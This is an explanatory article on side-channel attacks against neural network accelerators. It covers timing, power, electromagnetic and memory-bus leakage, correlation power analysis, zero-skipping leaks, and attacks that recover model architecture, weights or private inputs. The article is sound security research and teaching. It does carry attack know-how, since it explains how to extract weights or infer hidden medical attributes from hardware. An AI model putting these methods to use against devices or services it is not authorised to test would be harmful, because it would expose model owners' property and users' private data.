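# Side-channel leakage of neural network accelerators on FPGA and ASIC: how parallel processing elements obscure individual operations

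## What a neural network accelerator computes and what it can leak

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or a region of a chip, that does the arithmetic of neural networks faster and with less energy than a general-purpose processor. It is fast because many small, identical circuits calculate in parallel. As with any electronic device, outsiders can measure how long it takes to compute, how much current it draws from moment to moment, and the weak electromagnetic field it emits. If any of these measurements depends on private data, the device has a side channel. In the late 1990s, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun showed in *Differential Power Analysis* that power measurements can reveal the secret keys inside tamper-resistant devices.

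The weights of a neural network, the numbers it acquired in training, are the counterpart of a cryptographic key. They seem harder to recover than a key because a measurement of an accelerator's power shows the combined effect of all the circuits at work, not a single multiplication. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok et al., 2024) lists parallelism among the accelerator features that hinder attackers. But parallelism does not necessarily hide the individual weights, because a mixture of many signals can still contain traces of each. How much an attacker can recover depends on what the circuits compute, which bits change during the computation, and what the attacker already knows.

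### From one neuron to an array

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ of its own, adds up the products, adds a constant $b$ (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function $\phi$:

$$o = \phi\left(\sum_i x_i w_i + b\right)$$

A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero.

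Neuron A has weights 2, −4 and 1 and bias 1, and receives the inputs 3, 1 and 2. Its running sum starts at 0 and becomes 6 (adding 3 × 2), then 2 (adding 1 × −4), then 4 (adding 2 × 1). Adding the bias makes it 5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Neuron B in the same layer receives the same inputs but has weights −1, 2 and −3 and no bias. Its running sum becomes −3, then −1, then −7, which ReLU turns into 0.

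Each step of a running sum is one multiply-accumulate operation, or MAC. A processing element (PE) is a small circuit that performs one MAC per clock cycle. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) describes a PE as a multiplier, an adder, and a register that stores the running sum until the next cycle. In the paper's design, each PE serves one neuron, and every input goes to all PEs at once. Neurons A and B would occupy two PEs, and both would receive the 3 in the first cycle, the 1 in the second and the 2 in the third. With a hundred more PEs, the chip could process a hundred more neurons in the same three cycles.

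Larger accelerators often use a systolic array instead, a grid in which PEs pass values to their neighbours on each clock cycle. In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021) built two small arrays with an arrangement similar to Google's Tensor Processing Unit. Each PE stores one weight. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one column to the right per cycle, while partial sums move down the columns. Each row starts one cycle later than the row above it, so the inputs cross the grid as a diagonal wave. A column of three PEs takes five cycles to process three sets of inputs. A 3 × 3 grid takes seven and produces nine weighted sums.

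Dataflow is the choice of which values stay in place and which move. It affects leakage because it determines which values follow one another in a register. Under broadcast, a PE's register holds the successive partial sums of one neuron. In Li and colleagues' array, it holds the sum up to one particular weight, for one set of inputs after another. An attacker who assumes the wrong dataflow will look for bit changes that never happen.

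Either design can run on an FPGA or an ASIC. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip of generic logic, memory and arithmetic blocks that the user connects by loading a configuration file, the bitstream. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has one function, which the manufacturer fixes permanently. Researchers can therefore change the number of PEs on an FPGA and measure again, as Brosch and colleagues did, but they cannot do this on a finished ASIC. Potluri and Koushanfar found in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) that 64 percent of published attacks and defences concern serial hardware, although parallel accelerators dominate the products on sale.

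### What an outsider can measure

Timing analysis uses differences in how long a computation takes. On a microcontroller, which works through a network step by step, an attacker can even time individual operations. Power analysis uses the current that the chip draws. Electromagnetic (EM) analysis uses the changing magnetic fields that moving charges create around the chip, which an antenna picks up. Most of what holds for power also holds for EM. An important difference is that a power measurement covers the whole chip, whereas a small probe close to the surface can pick up signals from one part more strongly than from the rest.

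The raw material of power and EM analysis is the trace, a series of measurements over the time of a computation. Why should a trace contain anything about data? Whenever a transistor's gate gains or loses charge, electrons flow, and this flow consumes power and radiates, as Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, explain. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the usual formula for the power that goes into switching:

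$$P_{\text{dynamic}} = \alpha\, C_L\, V_{DD}^2\, f$$

Here $C_L$ is the electrical capacitance that the circuit has to charge, $V_{DD}$ the supply voltage and $f$ the clock frequency. The factor $\alpha$ is the fraction of the time that transistors spend switching. The first three hardly depend on the numbers in a computation. But $\alpha$ does, since a bit that keeps its value costs almost nothing and a bit that flips costs energy. (Chips also lose some power through currents that flow without any switching, a loss that has grown as transistors have shrunk.)

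The table tracks the registers of the two neurons. Each register has eight bits and stores negative numbers in two's complement, so −1 is eight ones.

| Cycle | Input | Register of A | Flips in A | Register of B | Flips in B | All flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 → 6 (00000110) | 2 | 0 → −3 (11111101) | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 → 2 (00000010) | 1 | −3 → −1 (11111111) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 → 4 (00000100) | 2 | −1 → −7 (11111001) | 2 | 4 |

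The supply line carries something like the last column, plus the effect of everything else on the chip.

Two simple leakage models turn register contents into expected power. The Hamming distance model takes power to be proportional to the number of bits that differ between the old value and the new one, which is what the columns of flips count. The Hamming weight model counts the ones in the new value alone. In cycle 1 the models agree, because the registers start at zero. In cycle 3 they disagree about A: its new value, 4, contains a single one, yet two bits flipped. Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, treat Hamming weight as the special case in which the old value is zero, and they write the general model as

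$$W = a\,H(D \oplus R) + b$$

where $W$ is the power, $D$ the new value, $R$ the old one, $H(D \oplus R)$ the number of differing bits, $a$ a scale factor, and $b$ everything else the chip consumes. The formula rests on strong simplifications. A flip from 0 to 1 costs as much as one from 1 to 0, all bits of the word count equally, and $b$ has nothing to do with the data. Brier and colleagues found that the model fitted the chips they measured well all the same, often with correlations between 60 and more than 90 percent. Those were processors that handle one word at a time, however, and in a parallel array the last simplification is under strain. There, $b$ includes all the other PEs.

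The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) expresses how bad this is. It is the variance of the power that the operation of interest causes, divided by the variance of everything else:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{Var}(P_{\text{interest}})}{\text{Var}(P_{\text{rest}})}$$

For an attacker who wants the weights in processing element A, the bit flips in processing element B count as noise. The power that other operations use at the same moment is called algorithmic noise. An attacker can average out the measuring instrument's noise by running the same input many times, but averaging does not reduce the noise from B, which repeats exactly the same flips on every run.

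### From traces to secrets

Lecture slides by Nagpal (2024) sort analysis methods by whether the attacker uses a few traces or many and whether the attacker studied a similar device beforehand.

Simple power analysis requires only one or a few power traces. The analyst looks for patterns that the operations themselves produce, such as a long repetitive stretch during a convolution. Researchers studying accelerators use it mainly to find the coarse structure of a network.

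Finding a number from traces takes statistics, as an experiment by Kocher and colleagues (2011) shows. They recorded 4,000 traces of a smart card encrypting random data with AES, a standard cipher, under a key they knew, and sorted the traces by the value of one bit in an intermediate result. At the moment the card computed that bit, the readings averaged 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, but readings within each group scattered by about 10 units. A single trace therefore reveals almost nothing about the bit, while averaging thousands of traces clearly separates the two groups.

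Correlation power analysis (CPA), which Brier and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to whole words. The analyst knows the inputs and uses a leakage model to predict the power for each input under every possible value of a secret weight. The analyst then picks the value whose predictions correlate best with the measured power. An eight-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so trying them all takes little computation. Telling the correct value from near misses is harder. In Brier and colleagues' model, a guess at the old register value that is wrong in one bit out of eight still reaches three quarters of the full correlation. Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, call this kind of test differential power analysis (DPA).

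In a profiling attack, the attacker measures how a device leaks instead of assuming a textbook leakage model. They take a second device of the same kind, load secrets they choose, and record its leakage for each one. *Template Attacks*, by Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, introduced the approach and presents it as the strongest form of side-channel attack possible in an information-theoretic sense. Profiling moves most of the work into preparation, but Lee and colleagues point out that the attack itself then needs far less data and may not need control over the inputs.

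Designers who want to know whether a chip leaks can avoid all this guessing with a statistical test. They run the device many times on one fixed input and many times on random inputs, and compare the average power of the two groups at each point in time with Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar X_1 - \bar X_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the group averages, and the denominator combines the scatter $s^2$ within each group with the number of traces $n$. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a sign of leakage. Kocher and colleagues' smart card figures, which come from traces sorted by a known bit rather than by fixed and random inputs, work out to a $t$ of about 15 with 2,000 traces in each group. With 20 in each, the same card would score about 1.5 and seem not to leak, so a low value may only mean that the tester stopped early. A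 high value shows that power depends on data, but it does not give the value of a weight. Schneider (2015), in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, notes that the test depends on no particular leakage model and that nobody can be sure of exploiting what a single test detects.

### What there is to steal, and who could steal it

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, distinguish three things an attacker may want from a deployed network: its architecture, its weights and biases, and its users' inputs.

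The architecture is the number, type and size of the layers. Companies often keep it secret for its own sake, but knowing it also helps an attacker extract the weights. Every weight-extraction method in Horváth and colleagues' survey either recovers the architecture first or assumes that the attacker knows it.

Weights are expensive to produce because training takes data, computing time and expertise. A thief who obtains them along with the architecture has a working copy of the network to use or sell without paying for any of these. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) adds that stolen weights help people craft inputs that fool the original network and find out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Weights are also the hardest target to extract. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), no known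 attack has extracted all layers of a realistic trained network from a device in the field, and exact recovery under realistic conditions remains an open problem. However, a copy that classifies about as well as the original may be enough for a thief, and extracting one takes far fewer traces.

Leaked inputs are a concern for privacy rather than ownership, because they can be medical scans, identity documents or security camera images. An attacker can breach privacy without recovering the image, for example by learning that the network is processing a scan of a malignant tumor rather than a benign one.

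What an attacker can recover depends on their access to the device. In the basic case, the attacker has the device in a lab, can measure its power consumption or EM emissions, and usually knows or can choose the inputs. Companies increasingly put neural networks into cameras, drones and cars, which gives people they have no reason to trust physical access to the hardware.

An attacker who also owns an identical device can add profiling. Lee and colleagues consider this realistic because anyone can buy a second copy of a commercial product. But Chari and colleagues' method requires a device that the attacker can program freely, so a second camera whose maker has locked the weights inside can't be used for it.

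A remote attacker does not need physical access to the hardware. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) study a cloud customer whose circuit sits on the same FPGA as the victim's accelerator. The two circuits are logically isolated but share a power supply, so the attacker can build a sensor from the FPGA's own logic that detects small voltage drops as changes in signal delay. This threat is currently limited to research boards. Amazon still assigns each of its cloud FPGAs, including the current F2 generation, to one customer at a time, as Etim and colleagues acknowledge. Their work concerns the shared FPGAs that other researchers are developing.

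## Why single operations cannot be timed in an array

According to the parallelism argument, the weights in an accelerator are safe because nobody can observe the operation of a single PE. This premise mostly holds for timing, and the number of PEs is only part of the reason. Even an accelerator with one PE would leak little through timing, because a PE usually takes the same time whatever numbers it multiplies.

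### The same time for any numbers

On small processors, by contrast, the time an operation takes can depend on its inputs. Many microcontrollers have no circuit for multiplying floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation), so software has to build the product from simpler instructions, and some numbers need more instructions than others. *Leaky Nets* (2021) reports such timing leaks on an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a RISC-V core for multiplication, ReLU and several other steps. Software typically implements ReLU as a comparison followed by a jump, so if the sum is negative, the program takes a different path and writes a zero. For neurons A and B, whose sums were 5 and −7, a clock precise enough to separate the two paths would show that B's sum was negative.

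A PE has no instructions that it could skip to finish early. Its multiplier is a circuit of logic gates, and when two numbers arrive, the output settles after a short delay as changes pass through the gates. This delay varies slightly with the numbers, but it does not affect when the result appears, because a register copies the output only at the next clock tick. Designers make the interval between ticks long enough for the slowest case.

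ReLU is even simpler in hardware. A small circuit checks the sum's sign bit, which shows whether the sum is negative, and outputs either the sum or zero. Neuron A's 5 and neuron B's zero come out in the same clock cycle. Lee and colleagues say this is why neural network accelerators lack the timing differences known from microcontrollers. They add that accelerators generally follow a fixed schedule without conditional branches, so only coarse patterns can be timed, such as a layer's total cycle count.

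Pipelining and a shared clock also obscure when each operation starts and ends. Designers often split a MAC into stages separated by registers, so that the PE can begin a new MAC every clock cycle while earlier ones are still in progress. If a MAC passes through three stages, the PE works on three MACs at once. Because the PEs share a clock, they also start and finish their steps together. A visible edge in a trace therefore marks a clock tick, and every active PE contributes to it.

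Single operations in an array cannot be timed even with more precise instruments. Li and colleagues ran their arrays at only 1.5 MHz because their oscilloscope could not sample fast enough for a higher speed, and they took over 300 readings per clock cycle. Their traces show a clear pulse for every cycle, but each pulse combines the activity of all the PEs working in that cycle. They could tell which cycle contained a given MAC because they knew the schedule and had added a signal that marked the start of the computation.

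### Counting the cycles of a small array

The schedules of those arrays, a column of three PEs and a 3 × 3 grid, are simple enough to work out by hand. Both arrays process three input vectors of three numbers each, one number per row.

The PE in the top left corner starts on the first vector in cycle 1, on the second in cycle 2 and on the third in cycle 3. Each step down or to the right adds one cycle, so the PE in row $r$ and column $c$ handles vector $v$ in cycle

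$$t = v + (r - 1) + (c - 1)$$

The last MAC happens in the bottom right corner, on the last vector. With $R$ rows, $C$ columns and $V$ vectors, the whole computation takes

$$T = R + C + V - 2$$

cycles. For the single column, that is 3 + 1 + 3 − 2 = 5, and for the grid 3 + 3 + 3 − 2 = 7, which are the numbers that Li and colleagues give for their designs.

Neither formula contains a weight or an input. In one experiment, Li and colleagues loaded the column with the weights 120, 73 and −96, but three zeros would have taken the same five cycles.

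The first formula also gives the number of PEs at work in each cycle:

| Cycle | MACs in the 3 × 1 array | MACs in the 3 × 3 array |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | – | 3 |
| 7 | – | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 27 |

The grid performs three times as many MACs as the column in only two more cycles. In its busiest cycle, seven PEs are active, because the top left one has already finished and the bottom right one has not yet begun. Li and colleagues saw this rise and fall in activity in their measurements, with the largest voltage pulses in the middle of the computation. The grid performs a single MAC only in the first and last cycles. Even there, the MAC takes one clock cycle whatever its operands, so its duration reveals nothing about them, though its power consumption might.

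In larger arrays, a single MAC accounts for even less of the time. By the same formula, a 256 × 256 grid of PEs would process 1,000 vectors in 1,510 cycles, performing about 65.5 million MACs, or more than 43,000 per cycle on average. Timing the computation perfectly would reveal only the total of 1,510 cycles.

A real accelerator takes longer than the formula predicts because it also has to load weights, wait for memory, and split layers that are larger than the array. But in a design that does not treat zeros specially, this extra time depends on how many values the accelerator moves, not on what they are.

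### What the duration of a layer gives away

The duration of a computation still depends on its size, so timing can reveal something about the shape of a layer, though the effect can be small. Horváth and colleagues compared two convolutional layers on a commercial FPGA board. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Both kernels had four weights, one arranged in a single row and the other in a two-by-two square, and both layers took a 224 × 224 grayscale image as input.

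For a kernel of height $k_h$ and width $k_w$ that moves across an image of height $i_h$ and width $i_w$ in steps of $s$ pixels, they give the number of positions $C$ and the number of multiplications $M$ as

$$C = \frac{i_w - k_w + 1}{s} \cdot \frac{i_h - k_h + 1}{s}, \qquad M = k_h \cdot k_w \cdot C$$

With steps of one pixel, the square kernel has 223 × 223 = 49,729 positions and needs 198,916 multiplications. The flat kernel has 221 × 224 = 49,504 positions and needs 198,016, which is 900 fewer, or less than half a percent. Horváth and colleagues found the two EM traces hard to tell apart at first glance, but on closer inspection one layer took slightly longer. An attacker who had recorded the patterns of many kernel shapes beforehand could use that time difference to identify the kernel shape.

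Such an attacker would first have to consider that the kernel might be flat. Every architecture-extraction method in Horváth and colleagues' survey assumes square kernels, so each would probably identify the 1 × 4 kernel as 2 × 2.

Kernels of different shapes can require the same number of operations. On a 28 × 28 image, a 3 × 4 kernel and a 4 × 3 kernel each have 650 possible positions and need 7,800 multiplications. Horváth and colleagues could still distinguish their EM traces, probably because the accelerator loads pixels in a different order for a tall kernel than for a wide one. A trace can therefore show more about a layer than its number of operations, but this additional information also concerns the kernel's shape, not its weights.

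Parallel hardware also makes it harder to infer the number and size of a network's layers. On simple processors, an analyst can often count the layers by looking at the trace and estimate the number of neurons in a layer from how long it runs. Horváth and colleagues note that on FPGAs and graphics processors (GPUs), parallelism often makes even counting layers impossible. Small differences in layer size can also disappear from the running time. If an array has 256 columns, assigns one neuron to each column and always runs its full schedule, layers of 300 and 500 neurons both take two passes.

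### Traffic to and from memory

An attacker can also learn the shape of a layer from memory traffic. Neural networks are usually too large for the memory on the accelerator chip, so weights and intermediate results move between the accelerator and separate memory chips. Someone with access to the memory bus that connects the chips can watch this traffic. Horváth and colleagues class memory access patterns as a logical side channel, as opposed to physical ones such as power.

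Encrypting the data does not close this channel, because the observer can still see the address and time of each request and whether it is a read or a write. The accelerator writes each layer's output to memory and then reads it back as the next layer's input. As Lee and colleagues explain, a read from recently written addresses therefore marks the boundary between two layers, and the amount of data gives the size of the intermediate result. Weights are easy to tell apart from these results because the accelerator reads them but never writes them.

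Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) showed that an adversary who can feed inputs to an accelerator and observe its memory accesses can infer the network's structure despite encryption. In *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, Weerasena and Mishra (2023) report that this attack left 24 possible structures for AlexNet, an image classifier. They recovered the actual structure by also exploiting how an array reuses data.

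*Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes an attack that uses only a record of how busy the memory bus is over time, without the memory addresses. A classifier finds the boundaries between layers in this record and then estimates each layer's dimensions.

These attacks require an exposed memory bus. Data-center GPUs commonly have none, because the manufacturer puts the memory chips into the same package as the processor. Lee and colleagues point out that many consumer GPUs and neural network accelerators still use separate memory chips.

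An accelerator that treats zeros like any other number makes the same memory accesses in the same order for every input and for any weight set of the same size, so its traffic depends only on the network's shape. But many designers have good reasons to treat zeros differently.

### Hardware that treats zeros differently

In many networks, ReLU turns a large share of the intermediate results into zeros. Many networks also have zero weights because developers prune the networks, setting unimportant weights to zero to make them smaller. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a running sum, and storing zeros wastes memory traffic. A design that skips zeros or leaves them out of memory is faster and uses less energy, but its execution time or memory traffic depends on the data again.

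Hua and colleagues found that accelerators that remove zeros during operation leak information about the values of the weights through their memory traffic, even if the data is encrypted. Suppose a layer produces the four outputs 5, 0, 0 and 2. An ordinary accelerator writes four values to memory, while one that removes zeros writes two, plus some information about their positions. The observer learns how many of the layer's sums were positive. Since each sum depends on the weights, this is information about the weights, and it accumulates if the observer can choose the inputs.

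Even if the accelerator computes the four sums simultaneously, in four processing elements that no one can observe separately, it still has to store the results, and the amount of data it stores depends on their signs. This contradicts the parallelism argument more directly than anything timing reveals about layer sizes. The finding applies only to designs that remove zeros from the traffic and to attackers who can both see the memory bus and supply inputs.

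Skipping zeros inside the PEs affects time instead of traffic. Suppose a PE receives the eight inputs 3, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 0. If it skips the zeros, it needs three cycles instead of eight. Anyone who could time this PE alone would learn that five of the inputs were zero, though not which ones. Now suppose a second PE receives five nonzero inputs in the same period, and both must finish before the next batch begins. The batch takes five cycles, so an observer learns only that the first PE had at most five nonzero inputs. With hundreds of PEs, an observer would see only the time of the slowest one in each batch. Parallelism obscures individual operations, but the total time can still vary with the inputs.

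(Some designs merely switch off the multiplier when an input is zero. This saves energy but no time, so it leaves a mark in the power trace and none in the timing.)

How much an attacker can learn from skipped zeros depends on the hardware and the data. On a small processor that handles inputs one at a time, *Leaky Nets* could separate zero from nonzero inputs and reconstruct MNIST images of handwritten digits, whose blank background consists of zeros, reasonably well. The method cannot be applied to general images, which do not divide so neatly into zero and nonzero values.

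*NeuroPlug* (2024) describes HuffDuff, a 2023 timing attack on convolutional networks running on accelerators that exploit zeros. It exploits the edge of the image, where a convolutional layer performs fewer multiplications than in the middle because part of the kernel extends past the border. The skipped operations help an attacker work out the kernel's dimensions. *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) instead presents an attack that uses timing to predict how an embedded network that exploits zeros will classify its input.

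### Skipped zeros in commercial processors

*FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, from hardware already in wide use. It examined AVX and AMX, two instruction sets for fast arithmetic in Intel processors, and NVIDIA's A100, a data-center GPU. AMX multiplies whole matrices with a dedicated unit in the processor core. On all three, a neural network's running time depended on how many zeros it had to process.

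The attack targeted the private information that many online services add to a user's request from their own databases, not the weights or the user's input. A hospital system, for example, might receive a patient's number, look up the patient's medical history, feed it to a neural network and return only a decision, so the person making the request never sees the history. But different histories produce different numbers of zeros inside the network, which changes the response time. In one comparison, records with one surgical procedure code produced 4 percent more zeros than records with another, and the network processed them faster.

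Asher and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the hidden attribute from the response time. For ten surgical procedures, where random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, it was right in about 61 percent of cases on both types of Intel instructions and in 70 percent on the A100. For eleven kinds of medical images, it averaged only 25 percent on the A100, compared with 9 percent for random guessing. Accuracy also varied greatly within each data set. For example, the classifier recognized 99 percent of Caesarean sections but only 24 percent of blood vessel operations.

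These figures probably overstate what timing alone contributes. The classifier also received the network's answer and the attributes the attacker already knew, and these may point to a Caesarean section even without timing. Asher and colleagues measured the attacker's advantage over random guessing, but a comparison with the same classifier without response times would have been more informative.

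In a separate experiment on network size, larger networks generally leaked more, the opposite of what the parallelism argument would suggest. The smallest network, with 336 parameters, gave an accuracy of 50.1 percent, about what one would expect from guessing between two possibilities. The largest, with about a million, gave 99.4 percent. The increase was not steady, as a network 256 neurons wide leaked slightly less than one 128 neurons wide, and adding layers beyond the fifth also reduced the leak. Each skipped multiplication saves too little time to measure on its own, but in a large network the secret can affect thousands of them in the same direction, and the total time saved becomes easy to measure.

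Processors also change their clock speed with power draw, which could itself cause timing differences, so Asher and colleagues locked the clock speed. On AMX, processing zeros still used less energy than processing other values, which they take as confirmation that the hardware skips work.

Running times typically differed by 20,000 to 30,000 clock cycles. Asher and colleagues point out that this is about a hundred times more than earlier remote timing attacks relied on, and they consider their attack practical without any access to the victim's machine. At a clock speed of 3 GHz, however, 30,000 cycles last only ten microseconds, and delays on the public internet commonly vary by much more. An attacker far from the data center would therefore have a considerably harder time than one on the same network.

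Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings. Both said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks because the timing differences come from optimizations that make their products fast, and both recommended software defenses. Asher and colleagues estimate that turning off zero skipping on AMX would double the running time and raise the energy per operation by up to 25 percent. They propose instead to keep the optimization and delay every response until the slowest one would have been ready.

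## Why total power hides a single processing element

A PE takes the same time for every MAC, but its energy use varies because the number of bits that flip in its register depends on the weight and the input. A power trace could therefore reveal information about these values that timing cannot. According to the parallelism argument, the bit flips of neighbouring PEs hide those of any single PE. How well they do so depends on how many neighbours there are and, even more, on whether they all work on the same input.

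### One PE's share of the total

Brosch and colleagues split the power that a chip draws at any moment into four parts. One depends on the data and one on the kind of operation, one is constant, and the last is random noise. An analyst can subtract the constant part and average out the random part. In the best case for the analyst, both disappear. For someone interested in one particular PE, the remaining power $\hat P_{\text{total}}$ has two components:

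$$\hat P_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{exp}} + P_{\text{alg}}$$

$P_{\text{exp}}$, the exploitable part, is the power the target PE uses to store its running sum. $P_{\text{alg}}$, the algorithmic noise, is the power all the other PEs use to store theirs.

Suppose an array has $n$ PEs whose power varies equally, with variance $\sigma^2$, and independently of one another. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the $n-1$ other PEs contribute $(n-1)\sigma^2$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

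$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)\,\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{n-1}$$

With 2 PEs the SNR is 1. With 16 it is 1/15, or about 0.067, and with 256 it is 1/255, or about 0.004. Memory, control logic and the clock network also add noise, so the SNR would be lower on a real chip with independent PEs.

A low SNR does not stop correlation power analysis by itself. If the analyst guesses the target's weight correctly and the leakage model is perfect, the predictions equal $P_{\text{exp}}$, and their correlation with the total power is

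$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(P_{\text{exp}})}{\text{Var}(\hat P_{\text{total}})}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

The correlation is 0.71 for 2 PEs, 0.25 for 16 and about 0.06 for 256. A correlation estimated from $N$ traces is typically off by about $1/\sqrt N$. With 100 traces, an error of about 0.1 would hide a correlation of 0.06. With 10,000 traces, the error falls to about 0.01, and the correlation is clearly visible. In this model, doubling the number of PEs roughly doubles the number of traces the attacker needs.

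The independent noise of the other PEs also multiplies the correlation of a wrong weight guess by $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose a wrong guess produces predictions that have a correlation of 0.6 with the target PE's power. In an array of 16 PEs, its correlation with total power is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the right guess. Because every guess is scaled by the same factor, their ranking doesn't change. If real arrays behaved like this, parallelism would slow an attacker down but never stop one.

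To test guesses about a single PE, an attacker needs power traces from different inputs. The other PEs' bit flips then vary from run to run, and over many runs they don't favour any one guess.

### Parallel encryption hardware

Encryption hardware comes close to the model of independent noise. The AES-128 cipher combines each byte of a 16-byte block with its own key byte and passes the result through an S-box, a fixed table that replaces every byte value with another. A fast chip can do this for all 16 bytes at once. An attacker who wants the first key byte then measures the combined power of all 16 S-boxes, but if the data is random, the inputs to the other 15 are independent of the input to the first.

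Kocher and colleagues argue that, with enough traces, an attacker can isolate even an extremely small correlation in total power, down to the effect of a single transistor in a large device. They recovered a complete AES key from an FPGA in 125 seconds, including the time to collect the measurements. Each encryption leaked less information on the FPGA than on their smart card, but the FPGA performed so many more encryptions per second that they recovered its key sooner.

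In *Towards Super-Exponential Side-Channel Security with Efficient Leakage-Resilient PRFs* (2012), Medwed, Standaert and Joux simulated attacks on parallel S-boxes. The effort of finding a key byte fell almost exponentially as the simulated attacker saw more random inputs. They concluded that parallelism is not sufficient for security and proposed supplementing it by feeding the same byte to every S-box.

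With identical inputs, the attacker cannot tell the key bytes apart. The analysis produces one ranked list of candidates for all 16 key bytes instead of a separate list for each. Even if the 16 correct bytes occupy the top 16 places, the attacker still does not know which of the 16! (about 21 trillion) possible orders is right.

The correct bytes do not always rank highest, either. In *Unknown-Input Attacks in the Parallel Setting*, Medwed, Standaert and colleagues later simulated the same defence against an attacker who saw every possible trace without measurement noise. If an analysis ranked all the correct bytes first, in random order, a given correct byte would have an average rank of 8.5 with 16 S-boxes and 16.5 with 32. The results agreed with this kind of calculation for up to eight S-boxes, but the average rank was 11.2 with 16 and 27.1 with 32. The noise from the other S-boxes now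 depended on the key, so it did not average out, and some incorrect bytes ranked among the most likely.

A neural network accelerator that broadcasts each input to all processing elements gives them identical inputs in normal operation, whereas cryptographers have to arrange this deliberately.

### How a wrong weight can win

In a small example of shared inputs, two PEs have the weights 5 and 11 and receive the same whole-number input from 0 to 7. Their registers start at zero, so in the first cycle each register flips one bit for every 1 in its binary product. The example assumes that the chip consumes no other power and that the measurement is perfect.

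| Input | Ones in 5 × input | Ones in 11 × input | Total power | Ones in 3 × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

No PE contains the weight 3, yet the last column follows the total power better than either true column does. At the inputs 3 and 6, the first PE has unusually many ones and the second unusually few, so these differences cancel in the total. The total still has a peak at 5 and a smaller one at 7, and the multiples of 3 happen to have the same two peaks.

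The next table compares the correlations with those from a second case, in which each PE receives its own random inputs and the analyst bases the predictions on the first PE's inputs.

| Guessed weight | Correlation, same input for both PEs | Correlation, separate inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (in neither PE) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 7 (in neither PE) | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 11 (second PE) | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 5 (first PE) | 0.83 | 0.66 |

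With separate inputs, all the correlations are lower, but the correct weight of the first PE has the highest. With a shared input, two wrong weights correlate more strongly than either correct one. More traces would not change this, because the first table already covers every possible input.

Two PEs hide their weights only for some pairs of values. If they hold 3 and 5, for example, the guess 5 has the highest correlation of all odd weights up to 15, even when both PEs receive the same input. Each additional PE adds another pattern to the total power, which makes it less likely that the best-matching guess is a weight held by one of the PEs.

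Multiplication makes the weights even harder to recover because similar weights give similar products. For a positive input, doubling the weight shifts the product's bits one place left and leaves the number of ones unchanged, so 5, 10 and 20 are indistinguishable in the first cycle even with a single PE. Li and colleagues call this effect aliasing. They explain that it hardly arises in AES because the S-box scrambles its input so thoroughly that a wrong key byte gives predictions unrelated to the correct ones. In their arrays, the aliasing was strong for a PE that only multiplied and nearly absent for one that added its product to an earlier sum.

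The calculated correlation between bit flips in different PEs of a 3 × 3 systolic array was about zero for most pairs, but 0.29 for one pair and −0.13 for another. In both of these pairs, the two registers being compared depended on the same input at the same moment. After an input moves one column to the right, the PE there multiplies it by a new weight while the partial sum it helped form in the previous column moves down to the next PE. The PEs in a systolic array therefore also share inputs, though less completely than in a design that broadcasts them.

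### Brosch and colleagues' simulation

Before Brosch and colleagues published their analysis in January 2026, researchers generally assumed that whole-chip power was of little use for attacking highly parallel accelerators, but nobody had worked out the limit in detail. Brosch and colleagues looked for the largest number of processing elements at which correlation power analysis can still find a weight from whole-chip power.

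The simulation of the broadcast design used eight-bit weights and inputs and a 32-bit register for each running sum. It used the Hamming weight model for the first multiplication, when the register still contains zero, and the Hamming distance model for later ones. It did not include the multipliers, the adders or any random noise.

These assumptions favour the attacker, whose predictions come from the same leakage model that generated the power values. With a single PE, the correct guess therefore has a correlation of exactly 1. The result for each number of PEs is an average over 10,000 simulations with random weights and inputs.

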